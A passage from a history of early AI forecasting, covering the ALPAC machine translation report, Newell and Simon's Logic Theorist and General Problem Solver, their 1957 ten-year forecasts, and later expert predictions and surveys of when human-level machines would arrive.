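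Hutchins also doubts the total of $20 million. The figure includes conferences, ALPAC's own costs, research in Britain and, he believes, a good deal of Air Force spending on computer equipment. He estimates that American spending on machine translation research was closer to $12–13 million, but agrees that the return was poor.

The committee's definition treated any need for editing as failure. This may seem unfair, since JPRS also edited its human translators' work, at about $1.50 per 1,000 English words. But the Air Force spent about $11 per 1,000 Russian words on editing, more than it cost to produce the raw translation, so it was reasonable to say that people were still doing most of the work.

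### Funding after 1966 and the long recovery

The academy published the report in November 1966. Hutchins writes that it ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. He adds that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was almost shameful.

Machine translation research in the United States was already declining before the ALPAC report appeared in 1966. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Air Force support fell from $2 million in the 1964 fiscal year to $680,000 in 1965, though it had also fluctuated in earlier years. After the report, Wayne State University continued its work until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC probably turned the decline into a long absence of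 American research, while work continued in Europe and Japan.

One of the systems that ALPAC cited as a bad example was a forerunner of Systran. It came from Computer Concepts, a company Peter Toma set up after leaving Georgetown in 1962, and its sample translation left words such as KOSMONAVTAMI ("by cosmonauts") in Russian. Xerox used Systran in the late 1970s with deliberately simplified English. Meteo, a Canadian system, had succeeded in the mid-1970s by translating only weather forecasts. Both depended on narrow or controlled language, much as Dostert had proposed starting with one technical field at a time.

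At the end of the 1980s, IBM's Candide project revived statistical translation, which researchers had abandoned in the early 1960s. A statistical system learns from a large collection of existing translations, so linguists do not have to write a code for every ambiguous noun. It estimates how often a word or phrase in one language corresponds to each possible phrase in the other, then combines this with estimates of which word sequences are common in the target language. In the 2010s, neural networks that learned from the same kind of data replaced these systems, and they could use the whole sentence when choosing a word. Large language models came next, and they learn from far more text, most of it not translations.

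Progress was slow for most of this time. In 1995, almost thirty years after the ALPAC report, Hutchins wrote that the output of every commercial system still needed editing before publication, and he expected most future systems to need it too.

### Machines and human translators in 2025 and 2026

The main public comparison takes place each year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Annotators grade the output of many systems alongside human translations of the same texts. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation came first in five of the six language pairs for which experts had marked individual errors, according to Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*. In 2024 it came first in none of three. Between 19 and 87 per cent of the segments in the human translations contained at least one error, depending on the language pair.

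The best 2024 systems almost always scored at least 90 points out of 100, as *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) showed, so the organisers picked harder texts for 2025. Even so, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) placed the human translation in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one system did better than the human translator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

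These results do not show that machines beat the best translators. The quality of WMT's human translations depends on the translator, and in 2024 two translations of the same English texts into German ranked sixth and ninth. Kocmi and colleagues also found that the leading systems still had trouble with specialised terms, non-standard writing and grammatical gender, and did worst on transcribed speech. Literary texts, which ALPAC had considered probably unsuitable for machines, were the easiest.

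*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that leading models get wrong. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the female one. A human translator would see from "men's" that the nurses are men. Bar-Hillel raised a similar problem in 1960, but such errors are now occasional slips in otherwise fluent text. Contributors submitted the examples because models failed on them, so the collection does not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

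### Dostert's date and ALPAC's doubts

The later of Dostert's two dates was January 1959. If edited output counts, the Air Force had a working service in 1964, about five years late and for one language. Systems that translated restricted kinds of text with little human help arrived about twenty years after he spoke. Machine translation that can compete with people on general text, in many languages, came in the 2020s, more than sixty years late. That last standard is harsh, since he had talked only of "important functional areas", but he was still wrong by a wide margin if he meant translation without human editors.

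ALPAC's forecast was much more accurate. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", which remained a fair description of unedited translation of general text for at least thirty years. It did not say that machines would never translate well, as some readers wrongly concluded. It was less accurate about how translation would improve. It expected advances to come from a deeper understanding of language, but the systems that eventually succeeded learned from examples, although the committee did include statistics in its list of subjects worth funding.

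The ALPAC report's biggest mistake was to underestimate demand. The committee saw translation as a small business with a limited amount of work, which a few thousand people were already doing. It noticed that agencies wanted far more translation when it was free, and ignored the higher figure for that reason. When free translation appeared on the internet, hundreds of millions of people used it, mostly for texts that nobody would have paid a translator to read.

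## Newell and Simon's programs and their ten-year forecasts

While the translation projects were growing, Newell, Simon and Shaw were writing programs to prove theorems and play chess. On 14 November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, write music that critics admired and change the form of most psychological theories. His best evidence was a program called the Logic Theorist.

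### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell had started with chess, and the team had then tried geometry. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) write in *In Pursuit of Mind*, a history of Newell's research, that the team settled on logic partly because Simon owned a copy of the book. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* how the team first tested the program by having Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each act as one of its subroutines. RAND's JOHNNIAC computer produced the first proof on 9 August 1956.

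The theorems were about statements joined by words such as "or", "not" and "implies". Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, thought them about as hard as high-school geometry. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a consequence of statements earlier in the sequence. A program could simply apply the rules of logic to the axioms until the theorem turned up, but there are so many permitted sequences that it would almost always run out of time or memory first. The Logic Theorist therefore started from the theorem and worked backwards, using three methods in this order:

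1. Substitution. The program looked for a known theorem that would turn into the target if it replaced a variable with another expression throughout. It could also rewrite "A implies B" as "not-A or B", since *Principia* defines the one as the other. A match completed the proof.
2. Detachment. To prove B, the program looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", and then tried to prove A.
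3. Chaining. To prove "a implies c", it looked for a known theorem "a implies b", and then tried to prove "b implies c". It could also start from a known "b implies c" and try to prove "a implies b".

Detachment and chaining only replaced one problem with another. The program added each new problem to a list and applied the same three methods to it, so it built a search tree from the theorem towards the axioms.

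One of the shortest examples is the Logic Theorist's proof of "p implies p". The program derived it from the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)", both of which it already had.

- Substitution failed, because no stored theorem was similar enough.
- Detachment led to "p implies (q or p)". With "not-p" in place of q, this becomes "p implies (not-p or p)", which the program could rewrite as "p implies (p implies p)". A proof of p would therefore have been enough. But p stands for any statement, true or false, so no such proof exists.
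- Chaining found "p implies (p or p)". That left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, and substitution matched it to the axiom.

To avoid some of the dead ends, the program compared simple features of two expressions, such as how many different variables they contained, and attempted substitution only if those features matched. This heuristic ruled out about nine theorems in ten.

In the main experiment, the team gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it later. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in less than a minute each and most of the others in one to five minutes. A few took 15 to 45 minutes. It failed on the other 14, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. The time needed rose steeply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in a proof.

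The results also depended on what the program had in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about 10 seconds. It failed with only the axioms, but found a three-step proof in 15 minutes when it also had one useful theorem. Newell and colleagues compared supplying that theorem to giving a student a hint. But more knowledge could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems available, and only 15 with just the axioms and one well-chosen theorem, because the program had fewer dead ends to explore. This was a bad sign for proving new theorems the same way, since a mathematician may know thousands of results and can't pick out the useful one in advance.

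The team considered the heuristics essential. They estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. But they were comparing the program with a poor alternative. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for an IBM 704 that used a systematic procedure for this part of logic. It proved all of the book's theorems of this kind, more than 200, in under three minutes of proving time. The 704 was faster than the JOHNNIAC, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Simon answered such comparisons by saying that he and Newell had wanted to understand how people solve problems, not to build the fastest prover. That was a fair defence of the program as psychology, but it did little to support the forecast about theorems, which was about what computers would achieve.

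### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods applied only to logic, and Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a program that could use the same method on many kinds of problem. They recorded people thinking aloud while working on logic exercises. The subjects often compared what they had with what they wanted, then looked for a step that would reduce the difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means-ends analysis and made it the basis of the General Problem Solver (GPS), whose first flowchart dates from October 1957.

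GPS described every problem in terms of states, such as the position of pieces in a puzzle, and operators, the actions that change one state into another. It repeated three steps:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and choose the most important difference.
2. Choose an operator that reduces this kind of difference, using what the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* calls a "table of connections" between differences and operators.
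3. Apply the operator. If its conditions do not yet hold, make them a new goal and return to step 1.

A standard puzzle shows how the goals build up. A monkey is at the door of a room, a box is by the window, and some bananas hang from the ceiling in the middle, too high to reach. The monkey can walk, push the box, climb on it and grab the bananas. At the start, the important difference is that the monkey does not have the bananas, so GPS selects "grab". Grabbing requires the box to be under the bananas and the monkey to be on top of it. GPS works on the box's position first and selects "push", which requires the monkey to be next to the box. The new goal is to get the monkey to the window, which "walk" can achieve immediately. GPS then returns to the unfinished goals. The monkey pushes the box to the middle, climbs up and grabs the bananas.

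A person had already done much of the reasoning that makes this look like common sense. That person had decided that the positions of the monkey and the box mattered and that the colour of the walls did not, listed the four actions and their conditions, linked each kind of difference to an action, and ranked the differences. The order was important because if GPS had dealt with "the monkey is not on the box" first, the monkey would have climbed onto the box at the window and then had to get down to push it.

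According to Newell's (1963) *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, the general part of the program took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and made no reference to any subject. For each class of problems, a programmer had to add a "task environment" containing the operators, the table of connections, and routines for comparing objects and recognising differences. GPS-2-2 had only two complete task environments, one for symbolic logic (about 2,100 words) and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle (about 900). Newell described the program's ability to handle a wide range of tasks as an "aspiration".

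In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Halfway through every solution, one missionary and one cannibal have to go back together. This leaves more people on the starting bank than before, so a program that only made crossings that brought it closer to the goal would never solve the puzzle. GPS's operators for logic were patterns for rewriting expressions, which did not suit boat trips, so the puzzle needed a special routine for its moves.

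By the end of the 1960s, George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem, including the monkey and bananas. This made it general by the standards of the time, but all eleven problems were small and a person had formulated each one. Laird and Rosenbloom consider choosing the right operators and the relevant facts a key part of solving any problem, and GPS never attempted this. The difficulty had become a research topic by 1967, when Ernst and Newell published *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. Newell increasingly concentrated on the "limitations and inflexibilities" of the early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), and was still working towards a general theory of the mind in the last decade of his life.

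### The four forecasts of 1957

Simon gave the Pittsburgh talk, but he and Newell had written it together. The journal Operations Research published it the following year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules prevented it from competing;
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
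3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as "possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of ...".

Simon and Newell's argument for these forecasts depended on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. A well-structured problem has numerical variables, a clear goal and a known solution method that is fast enough to use. Operations research was good at these, but most important decisions in organisations were ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, not numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon and Newell thought that heuristic programs now allowed computers to begin to tackle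 such problems, and that intuition, insight and learning were no longer exclusive to humans.

Newell and Simon admitted that examples were "still very few". Apart from the Logic Theorist, they mentioned a program that learned to distinguish the letters O and A, one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one that played a fair game of checkers, and several that knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that it was aesthetically interesting. They based their forecasts on these programs and on the speed of recent progress.

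The examples supported only part of the argument. Logic is ill-structured in that it deals with symbols and the team had no efficient method for finding proofs. But its goal is clear, and the Logic Theorist could always check whether it had reached it. The same is true of chess and checkers. Of the programs in the talk, only the one for music clearly had a vague goal like the executive's, and Simon relied on a human to judge how well it had done.

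The speed of progress was also hard to judge in 1957. The Logic Theorist had found its first proof only fifteen months earlier, and all the theorems it had proved were already in a famous book. Simon and Newell did not estimate how much harder it would be to find an important new theorem. They also said that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. They gave no date for this, but Simon did in the 1960s.

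### Bellman's objection

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had introduced dynamic programming in 1953, objected in the same journal. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) began by advising anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time and country to follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. His more serious complaint was about the talk's announcement that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He thought it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully defining them.

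In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one. They wrote that they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans" (quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein).

The joke about optimism was a little unfair. Simon and Newell had risked being proved wrong by giving a date, so anyone could check their forecasts in 1967. Bellman's point about the words was stronger. The checkers program did improve with practice, but the Logic Theorist's learning consisted mostly of storing the theorems it had proved. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that it had "only a few learning mechanisms" and did not form concepts. If "learn" meant exactly what it means for people, listeners could reasonably expect much more.

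### New theorems, from four colours to 2026

The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem forecast is harder to score, because it could mean several different things.

The forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem had not come true by November 1967 on any reasonable reading. The closest result was probably SAM's lemma, which a mathematician and an interactive program found together in 1966. It settled an open question in lattice theory, but it was a minor result and the program had not found it alone.

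The first important theorem proved with essential help from a computer came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois showed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The question dated from 1852. They reduced it to nearly 2,000 cases, which computers took more than a thousand hours to check. The theorem was new and important, but Appel and Haken had devised the strategy, so it would be generous to say that a computer discovered the proof.

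In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians, including the logician Alfred Tarski, failed to find out. In 1996 William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to a program called EQP, which found a proof by itself after about eight days. The result was new, but its importance is questionable because little else depended on it.

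The word "discover" is also ambiguous. If the computer must think of the theorem as well as prove it, neither result counts, since people had posed both questions. But Simon and Newell also said that the Logic Theorist could "discover proofs", and they had always given it the theorems. If discovering a proof is enough, the Robbins proof met the forecast about 29 years late, provided that one accepts the result as important.

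Two results in the autumn of 2026 removed the doubt about whether computers could prove important theorems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. OpenAI's models then proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October, and the result implies two other central conjectures.

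The forecast has come true unless it also requires the machine to choose the question. If it requires solving a famous problem, it came true almost 59 years late. The method was very different from the one Simon and Newell had in mind, because the systems of 2026 are trained networks whose heuristics nobody wrote by hand.

### Music and psychology

By a lenient standard, the music forecast was nearly true when Simon made it. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had produced the ILLIAC music, a string quartet called the *Illiac Suite*, by having the computer generate notes at random and reject those that broke rules of composition. Simon's competent judge already found such music interesting. But the forecast was that critics, in the plural, would find "considerable" value in a computer's music, so Simon evidently expected something better.

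By 1967 composers such as Iannis Xenakis had used computers for works that musicians performed in concert halls. But Xenakis chose the mathematical procedures and reworked the output, and critics treated the music as his. Critics did not generally admire any body of computer-written music, so the forecast about music had failed, although less clearly than the ones about chess and theorems.

A stronger candidate came from the composer David Cope, whose program Experiments in Musical Intelligence analysed a composer's works and recombined their patterns into new pieces. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by the program and an imitation by a human composer. Most listeners thought the program's piece was the one by Bach. If that is enough, the forecast came true about thirty years late. But the listeners were not a panel of critics, and the program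 imitated a style that critics already admired. Music generators of the 2020s can produce a complete song from a written request, but people still argue about its aesthetic value, and no later program can settle whether the forecast has come true while critics disagree about what would count.

Psychologists adopted the computer more slowly than Simon had expected. Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter because its co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach. They found that the center had run no computer simulations of thinking as late as 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon could not persuade most of his younger colleagues at Carnegie either. He recalled that they stayed as close to behaviourism, which avoided theories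 about internal mental processes, "as they dared".

Personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon estimated that the number of researchers at Carnegie working on information-processing psychology had "probably doubled or tripled" between about 1973 and 1979. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the computer as a model of the mind once they were used to it as a tool, and Simon found this convincing.

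Most psychological theories are not programs, and large parts of the subject, such as social and clinical psychology, never adopted that form. But the forecast also allowed "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", a much looser standard that even "the mind works serially" could meet. In 1973 Newell complained that psychologists explained their findings through pairs of opposites, such as serial and parallel processing, and that this only made matters "muddier and muddier". The forecast failed for psychology as a whole, but on the looser reading much of cognitive psychology met it by around 1980, with theories of the kind that Newell found unsatisfactory.

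Simon judged the forecasts much more generously. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed to ask for the source of the chess forecast. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He had some grounds for satisfaction, since he was writing sixteen months after the chess victory and less than two years after the Robbins proof. But every forecast included the words "within ten years", and he had been wrong by about three decades on chess and theorems.

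### McCarthy's explanation

McCarthy offered an explanation for such mistakes in his 1974 *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, a response to Lighthill's critical survey of AI for the British research council. He rejected most of Lighthill's criticisms but had several of his own. Every now and then, he wrote, an AI researcher thinks of a general scheme that should be able to handle any problem once somebody gives it the necessary knowledge. His examples included GPS and PLANNER, a programming language from MIT. In both cases, he thought, the belief that all problem-solving would fit the scheme had "led to published predictions" with dates. If the inventors had been right about their schemes, they might have met those dates.

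He expected that one such scheme would probably prove adequate in the end, but said it would be "a great relief" to other researchers if inventors expressed their hopes more cautiously. His own preferred approach, formal logic, was open to a similar criticism. He included a simple logical scheme in his list and admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general heuristics for proving theorems.

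The explanation accounts for why Simon and Newell's 1957 forecasts gave the same ten years to chess, mathematics, music and psychology. These would be four separate problems unless one kind of program could solve them all. The dates fit the explanation less well. When Simon spoke in Pittsburgh, GPS was a month-old flowchart, and the programs he offered as evidence had each been written for a single task. If faith in a general scheme produced the forecasts, it was faith in heuristic search, and no one yet had a working GPS to test it on.

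## Dates given for human-level machines, and how many researchers shared them

In their 1957 talk, Simon and Newell expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Simon gave a specific timeframe three years later. Between 1959 and 1970 he, Minsky and the British mathematician I. J. Good forecast a human-level machine or something beyond it, and other writers attributed one more forecast to McCarthy and another to Minsky. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original texts while studying old AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Some of the best-known forecasts look different in context, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

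| Year | Forecaster | What he expected | Date implied | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | "a really useful artificial brain" | about 1972 to 1989 | his own report |
| 1960 | Simon | machines capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | his own essay |
| 1961 | Minsky | machines that "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "within our lifetime" | his own words |
| 1962 | Good | a machine that can design a better one | 1978 | his own words |
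| 1963 | McCarthy | "a fully intelligent machine" | 1973 | another researcher's account from 1988 |
| 1965 | Good | an "ultraintelligent machine" | probably by 2000 | his own article |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" | about 1992 to 1997 | his own book |
| 1970 | Minsky | a machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | a magazine quotation that he denied |
| 1970 | Good | an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | his own words |

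### Simon's twenty years

Simon's forecast comes from a 1960 essay on how automation would change organisations. Later accounts often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book, and this moves the forecast's deadline from 1980 to 1985. He was mainly discussing which jobs people would still hold in twenty years, and he thought comparative advantage would decide this.

Comparative advantage depends on what a worker gives up by doing one job instead of another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can type 100 letters or clean two offices, and a person can type five letters or clean one office. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up 50 letters for each office it cleans, while the person gives up only five. A firm that can't afford enough machines for everything will have them type and leave the cleaning to people. In the same way, Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough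 physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem-solving and some face-to-face services.

Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have meant a human-level machine. That reading seems too generous, because comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything. Simon could expect people to keep these jobs and still believe that machines would be able to do them. He made this distinction himself, saying that machines would "technologically" be capable of any work and that people would "economically" do best in certain kinds. The context does show that he was not predicting the end of human employment by 1980, although readers of the famous sentence alone might suppose he was.

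### Minsky and the Life quotation

Minsky was vaguer than Simon. In 1961 he said only that machines "may" surpass people within "our lifetime", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33 then and lived until 2016. In 1967 he went further and wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was 1997 at the latest. By then a computer could beat the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation. The 1967 prediction is the best evidence that Minsky was overconfident, because he published it himself and gave a rough date.

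The more notorious evidence is much weaker. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach wrote that when he checked this with other researchers, many thought the timetable a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years".

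Minsky denied the quotation as soon as it appeared and, according to Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, wrote a long rebuttal. He later called the words "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, complained that Darrach described watching the robot travel down a hall, although the laboratory had never demonstrated anything for him because it was changing computers at the time. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Three to eight years would also have been a large revision for Minsky, who had written "within a generation" only three years before.

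Minsky's own recollection is not very reliable either. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had believed in "realism" and cited McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing this before 1981, and in 2016 was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Even so, the quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast by Minsky. The claim that other researchers asked for fifteen years comes from the same reporter, so it is poor evidence of general opinion in 1970.

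### McCarthy's decade and Good's moving date

The only report of an early date from McCarthy is second-hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy set up his AI project at Stanford in 1963, he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec was writing 25 years later, and McCarthy may not have expected to meet the goal. Muehlhauser still guesses that McCarthy started out about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky, based partly on McCarthy's 2006 remark that the Dartmouth summer had disappointed him mainly because AI was "harder than we thought". By 1977 McCarthy was more cautious. He told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take five to 500 years.

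Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, made the most forecasts and stated them most carefully. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. This estimate applied only if such a brain was developed within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

In his 1962 forecast, Good reasoned that because the ancestors of human beings had evolved for billions of years and human beings themselves for only about a million, the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building a machine equal to a human baby would mostly be a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one, and an "explosive development in science" would follow. He guessed that this would happen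 in 1978 and cost 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

From 1965, I. J. Good wrote about an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000, and in 1970 he narrowed this to 1994, give or take ten years. His definition had become more demanding since 1959, but the machine he forecast in 1962 was already supposed to improve on its own design. Between 1962 and 1970, his date for something similar moved from 1978 to 1994, or two years later for every year that passed. No such machine existed by 2004, the end of his final range.

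### Researchers who doubted

The table contains forecasts from three people and the reported goal of a fourth. Most early publications on AI gave no date for a human-level machine, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

Some of them did speak up, including Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy and Minsky. In a 1961 panel discussion he argued that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might have to be a different type of computer, in which single components had no easily described function and only groups of them did anything recognisable. He warned that such a machine might be very difficult to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He expected the next ten or twenty years to bring "remarkable advances"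 from heuristic programs but little that was spectacular from simulated neurons.

John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, spoke at the same 1961 discussion and was a little more sceptical than Shannon. McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the computers of the day. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce said these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

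The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people and computers to work as partners, took a middle position. He reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. On that schedule, the partnership would last about fifteen years before machines could do the thinking alone, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

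Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly in the company of optimists, he might well have accepted Simon's and Minsky's views. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. His guess is hard to test because he already knew who had been right. But the disagreement was public and the doubters were eminent, so a sponsor in the early 1960s could have heard both opinions.

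### The RAND study of 1964

The RAND Corporation tried more systematically to find out what experts expected. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, receive a summary of everybody's answers, and then answer again. Because the experts never meet, they can't sway each other by being persuasive in person, and they can change their answers without having to back down in front of colleagues.

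Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for six panels, one of them on automation, and 82 replied to at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those who replied were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 members replied each time.

Members of the panel on scientific breakthroughs, for example, first suggested inventions that might appear within fifty years, including chemical control over heredity. They then divided their probability for each invention among a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each member thought it had an even chance of appearing. For control over heredity, the median was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. In the next round, Gordon and Helmer reworded the question and asked members whose dates fell outside a central range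 to explain their answers. The median moved to 2000, and the middle half of the answers now ran from 1989 to 2015. Gordon and Helmer could only guess how much of the change was due to the new wording.

The study is better evidence about expert forecasting in general than about AI researchers. It collected opinions on automation as a whole, and one possibility it raised was that further automation would cause serious social upheaval. The panels also disagreed widely, so it is risky to treat any one forecaster as representative of a field. Gordon and Helmer said they could not claim that the predictions were reliable, and that a study of this kind could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

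### The 1972 poll

The earliest known poll of researchers on human-level machines dates from 1972, and Donald Michie of Edinburgh published the results. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* does not establish whether Michie also ran the poll. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, makes it look very likely that he did, because archival records show Michie using the same questionnaire in June 1972 at a small conference beside Lake Como on the social implications of machine intelligence. Participants there received one copy for the first day and another for the last.

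They had to say when machines would have roughly the intelligence of an adult human:

- 27 per cent expected this within 20 years;
- 32 per cent expected it in 20 to 50 years;
- 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years. (The total is 101 because of rounding.)

Only about a quarter of respondents were roughly as optimistic as Minsky had been in 1967. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median answer at fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty. However, the form apparently offered only five choices, so someone who expected a human-level machine in thirty-five years may have had to choose fifty.

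The respondents did not dismiss the idea of powerful machines. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reprinted the answers on timing and also described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

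The poll's median date, 2022, was a much better forecast than Simon's 1980 or Good's 1994. Language models became widely popular at the end of 2022, and less than four years later OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether current systems already count as human-level depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

The poll does not show how many researchers agreed with Simon in 1960. By 1972 they had seen sixteen years of slow progress since Dartmouth, and people who had once shared his optimism could have lost it. Michie's own laboratory was also facing a hostile government review by then, although there is no evidence that this affected the answers. Grace concludes that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the very beginning, but soon reached something like modern views.

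### Ninety-five predictions and a mislabelled column

Much of the later argument about AI forecasts depends on a collection of public statements compiled by two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a time for human-level AI.

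To compare the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so the "three to eight years" of the Life article became 1975. Phrases such as "within thirty years" were harder, because they could describe either a range or a deadline. Simon's "within twenty years" would become 1970 if read as a range and 1980 if read as a deadline. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent machine, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

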